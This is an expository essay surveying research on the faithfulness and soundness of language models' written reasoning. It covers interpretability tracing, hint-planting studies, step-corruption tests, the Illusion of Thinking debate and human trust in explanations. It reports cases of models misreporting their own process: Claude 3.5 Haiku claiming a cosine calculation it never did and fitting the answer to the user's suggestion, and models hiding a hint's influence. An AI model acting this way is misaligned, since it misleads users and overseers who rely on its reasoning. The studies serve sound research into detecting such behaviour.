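Researchers can sometimes test faithfulness by looking inside the model. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same study where the model said it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59 but had used another method. When the researchers asked for the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps used the square root of 64, and so did the computation they traced. They then gave it a problem that needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't easily work out. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but they found no sign that it had. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards from that answer. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8, although the true value is about 0.755.

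With one invented example, these cases fill all four combinations:

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The square root of 0.64, found from the square root of 64 | "The professor thinks it's C, so it's C" |
| **Unfaithful** | 36 + 59 explained by carrying the 1 | A cosine chosen to fit the user's answer |

The explanation of 36 + 59 is wrong about what the model did, but it is a sound argument that the sum is 95. A reader who can check every premise and step needs only a sound argument. Faithfulness matters more to a reader who can't check them and treats the text as evidence of how the model works. If a chatbot writes that it compared the man's dose of acetaminophen with the daily limit, and it did, the man has some reason to expect a sensible answer when he asks about a different dose.

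Tracing can also reveal steps that a model doesn't write down. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that it represented Texas internally before answering Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the intermediate step helped cause the answer, as several theories of inference require.

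Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how the language model Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It represents each number by its remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds the remainders for each divisor separately. When the researchers altered these remainders, the month in the answer changed. But they had to push the values far beyond their normal range, and they call their account incomplete.

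These methods are hard to apply to long written reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what the model did with a prompt of only tens of words. They could trace only part of the computation, so the model may have done some work on the cosine that they couldn't see.

### Planting a hint

A simpler experiment needs no access to the model's internals. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues used a version of this method in 2023 and found that a suggested answer could change a model's answer without the written reasoning mentioning the suggestion.

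Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

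Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these runs, the model switched from its original answer to the wrong one suggested by the hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model.

These rates look much better than the ones from 2025, but they depend heavily on who does the counting. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways:

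| Share counted as faithful | Keyword search | Keywords, then a panel of three models | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Hints that invite flattery, such as a professor's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |

The keyword search looks for any mention of the hint, while the judge was meant to decide whether the text presents it as a reason for the answer. A model's text might mention the professor, work through some chemistry and choose C, without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for that choice. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the panel's count and seventh by the judge's. Chen's 39% for DeepSeek-R1 came from different prompts, a different version of the model and another classifier, so the higher figures for 2026 are not good evidence that models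 now disclose their use of hints more often.

The final answer is usually less informative than the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword count found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn of the hint.

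A hint study tests for only one influence, which the experimenter has planted. Whether the model mentions the hint doesn't establish whether the rest of its text accurately describes how it reached its answer. The result also doesn't settle whether the model reasons. A student who is swayed by a professor's opinion and doesn't mention it may still have reasoned about the question.

The studies also don't measure soundness, although in Young's experiments the two failures mostly went together. The hints pointed to wrong answers, so an argument for one of those answers almost always contains a mistake, though a few of the official answers are themselves wrong. A reader who knows the subject could find the mistake without knowing about the hint.

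### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Researchers can also alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and rewording it. The answer depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. An unchanged answer after a mistake is inserted is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored that step or corrected the mistake.

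*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites several newer findings of this kind. In one experiment, corrupting a step no longer affected the answer once the model was 70–85% of the way through its reasoning. Other researchers found that models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. There is also evidence that rewarding only correct answers during training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. This makes sense, because such training does not reward a model for describing its methods accurately.

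Yet writing the steps can make an enormous difference to the answer. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 300 logic puzzles of the kind people solve with a pencil. The model solved 81 times as many at its highest reasoning setting as it did with reasoning turned off. Steps added only after the answer was settled couldn't have this effect. But this doesn't show that the content of the text did the work, since a model that writes more also computes more. (Even the best model in the test solved only 27% of the puzzles.)

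### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Puzzles are useful for testing soundness because a simple program can check every step. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several reasoning models on four puzzles. They could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

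Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size the models also began to write less, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

The researchers also checked the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its written reasoning. On easy puzzles it often found a correct solution early, then went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found a correct solution only after many wrong ones, and on the hardest it never found one.

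Lawsen (2025) replied to Shojaee and colleagues within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving versions of the River Crossing puzzle that have no solution. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

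Lawsen also argued that models stopped because the lists of moves were too long. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program is also easier for a reader to check than a list of 32,767 moves.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers. They pointed out that models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also showed that length limits couldn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and by Lawsen's own estimate the limits shouldn't matter until about 12 disks.

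They answered the point about programs less well. They wanted to test understanding, and cited the Chinese room as a case of someone using tools effectively without it. But Searle's argument applies equally to a model without tools. If his argument is sound, writing out all 255 moves correctly wouldn't show understanding either.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials for each puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that length wouldn't matter, but the model still struggled at about eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves therefore didn't predict River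 Crossing's difficulty well.

### Collapse, or many small slips?

Accuracy can fall sharply without a sudden loss of ability. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, a solution of L moves is perfect with probability p^L. When L doubles with every added disk, even a small chance of error per move soon makes nearly every attempt fail.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula doesn't fit the data well, because a model's errors are not independent. In their own account, small errors in how the network directs its attention build up over a long task until they push the output past a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate, r, and roughly the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When the second number is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c comes to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).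 With invented error rates, the two formulas give:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 1% of moves go wrong independently | Perfect solutions by Raju and Netrapalli's formula, with r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 1% |

In the last column, the model looks almost perfect at five disks and hopeless at ten, although r never changes. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely, but it deviated systematically in some places and failed completely in one case. They offer it as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses. A person writing out 255 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, and we wouldn't conclude from that mistake that she couldn't reason.

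When a model fails a River Crossing puzzle of 11 moves, the failure is hard to explain as small errors adding up. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the puzzle may be rare on the web, so models had seen few examples of it. If so, that is evidence that the models had not learned a general method for such puzzles, at least in 2025.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the test to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again found sharp drops, often of more than 50 percentage points. They had assumed that genuine step-by-step reasoning would degrade gradually and that an abrupt drop would point to pattern matching. But they note that a fixed chance of error at each step also produces an abrupt drop in the Tower of Hanoi. An abrupt drop is therefore not enough on its own to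 distinguish step-by-step reasoning from pattern matching.

Newer models can also handle longer problems before they fail. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on the longest logic problems in one of its tests. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did somewhat less well, and most earlier models fell below 40%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around language models that carried out more than a million steps without a mistake, enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The models inside it can still make mistakes, but the system catches or avoids them.

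### Mistakes like people's

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey a wide range of errors, many of them known from psychology. Models reason worse about abstract or unfamiliar subjects. They give too much weight to whatever comes first, favour information that fits what they have already accepted, and change their answers when a question is reworded.

Song and colleagues leave open whether models reason as people do. They trace the biases that models share with people partly to training text, which contains people's mistakes, and partly to raters who have the same biases. The order in which a network processes text may also contribute. A model could therefore pick up a human bias without sharing the process that causes it in people. Shared biases are a practical problem for readers, who are likely to miss mistakes that seem natural to them when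 they check the text.

Sometimes models differ from people by being more logical. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one example, Mary says that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it. When asked whether he got the money, people tend to answer no, because they take Mary to mean "only if". Under the truth table for "if", the answer is unknown, since he might have got the money for something else.

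People who hear "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" take the pizza to be there whether or not he is hungry. Some of the models Morosi and colleagues tested followed the truth table perfectly and missed extra inferences like this one, while others applied a single interpretation to every sentence. The experiment counts the human reading as correct, so a model can score low even when its logic is flawless.

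This difference can mislead a reader even when the text is sound. Suppose a chatbot's reply contains the sentence "If you have liver disease, ask a pharmacist first". A man with a healthy liver will probably conclude that he needn't ask, but he should if he takes a blood thinner.

### What an explanation does to its reader

Written reasoning helps people only if it makes them more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. To test this, researchers have to observe what people do, because what people say about trust is a poor guide to how they act. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in several countries in which participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

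Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People working with the system did no better with explanations than without them. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported a similar result for language models, from a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. According to Lumbroso's summary in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the response gave a source they could check or its explanation contained a noticeable inconsistency.

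The length and wording of an explanation also affect how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when these came with its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to express as much doubt as the model's own probabilities justified.

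The people in these experiments may still have been reasonable to rely on the model. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and is right half the time when she relies on her own judgement. Explanations persuade her to follow an assistant on 80 questions instead of 60, and she can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

| | Questions on which she follows it | Wrong answers she accepts | Questions she gets right |
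|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right 80% of the time, no explanations | 60 | 12 | 68 |
| The same assistant, with explanations | 80 | 16 | 74 |
| Assistant is right 40% of the time, no explanations | 60 | 36 | 44 |
| The same assistant, with explanations | 80 | 48 | 42 |

With the better assistant, she accepts more wrong answers and still gets more questions right. An experimenter who counted only the accepted wrong answers would conclude that the explanations harmed her. Her reliance is reasonable if she has good evidence of the assistant's record, but such experiments often don't give people that evidence.

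But the explanation has given her no good reason to be more confident. If right and wrong answers come with equally convincing explanations, a convincing explanation is no evidence that the answer is right. She would have done just as well to follow the assistant on 80 questions because of its record. An explanation helps only if she can find mistakes by checking it.

Lumbroso proposes that AI systems should record, for every important choice, the condition that would have changed it. A user could then change that condition and ask again, as in the test with the cold remedy. Lumbroso acknowledges that a model could invent such a condition, but an invented one may fail the test. Passing the test would be evidence that the stated reason affects the answer, though the user would still have to check whether that reason is true.

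People may also stop checking a system as they get used to it. An hour-long experiment can't show what people do after using a chatbot every day for a year, but older research on automation gives some grounds for concern. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. Those whose system had been consistently reliable missed more of its failures than those whose system had varied in reliability, but only when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

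Unlike people in the flight simulation, chatbot users can discover many errors only by looking something up. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an algorithm falls quickly once people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy, but a user who has stopped checking won't see those mistakes. To find out whether people check less as they use a chatbot more, researchers could plant occasional errors in its answers over several months and record how often users open the sources. They would also need to measure the chatbot's reliability, because checking less is sensible if the answers have become good enough.
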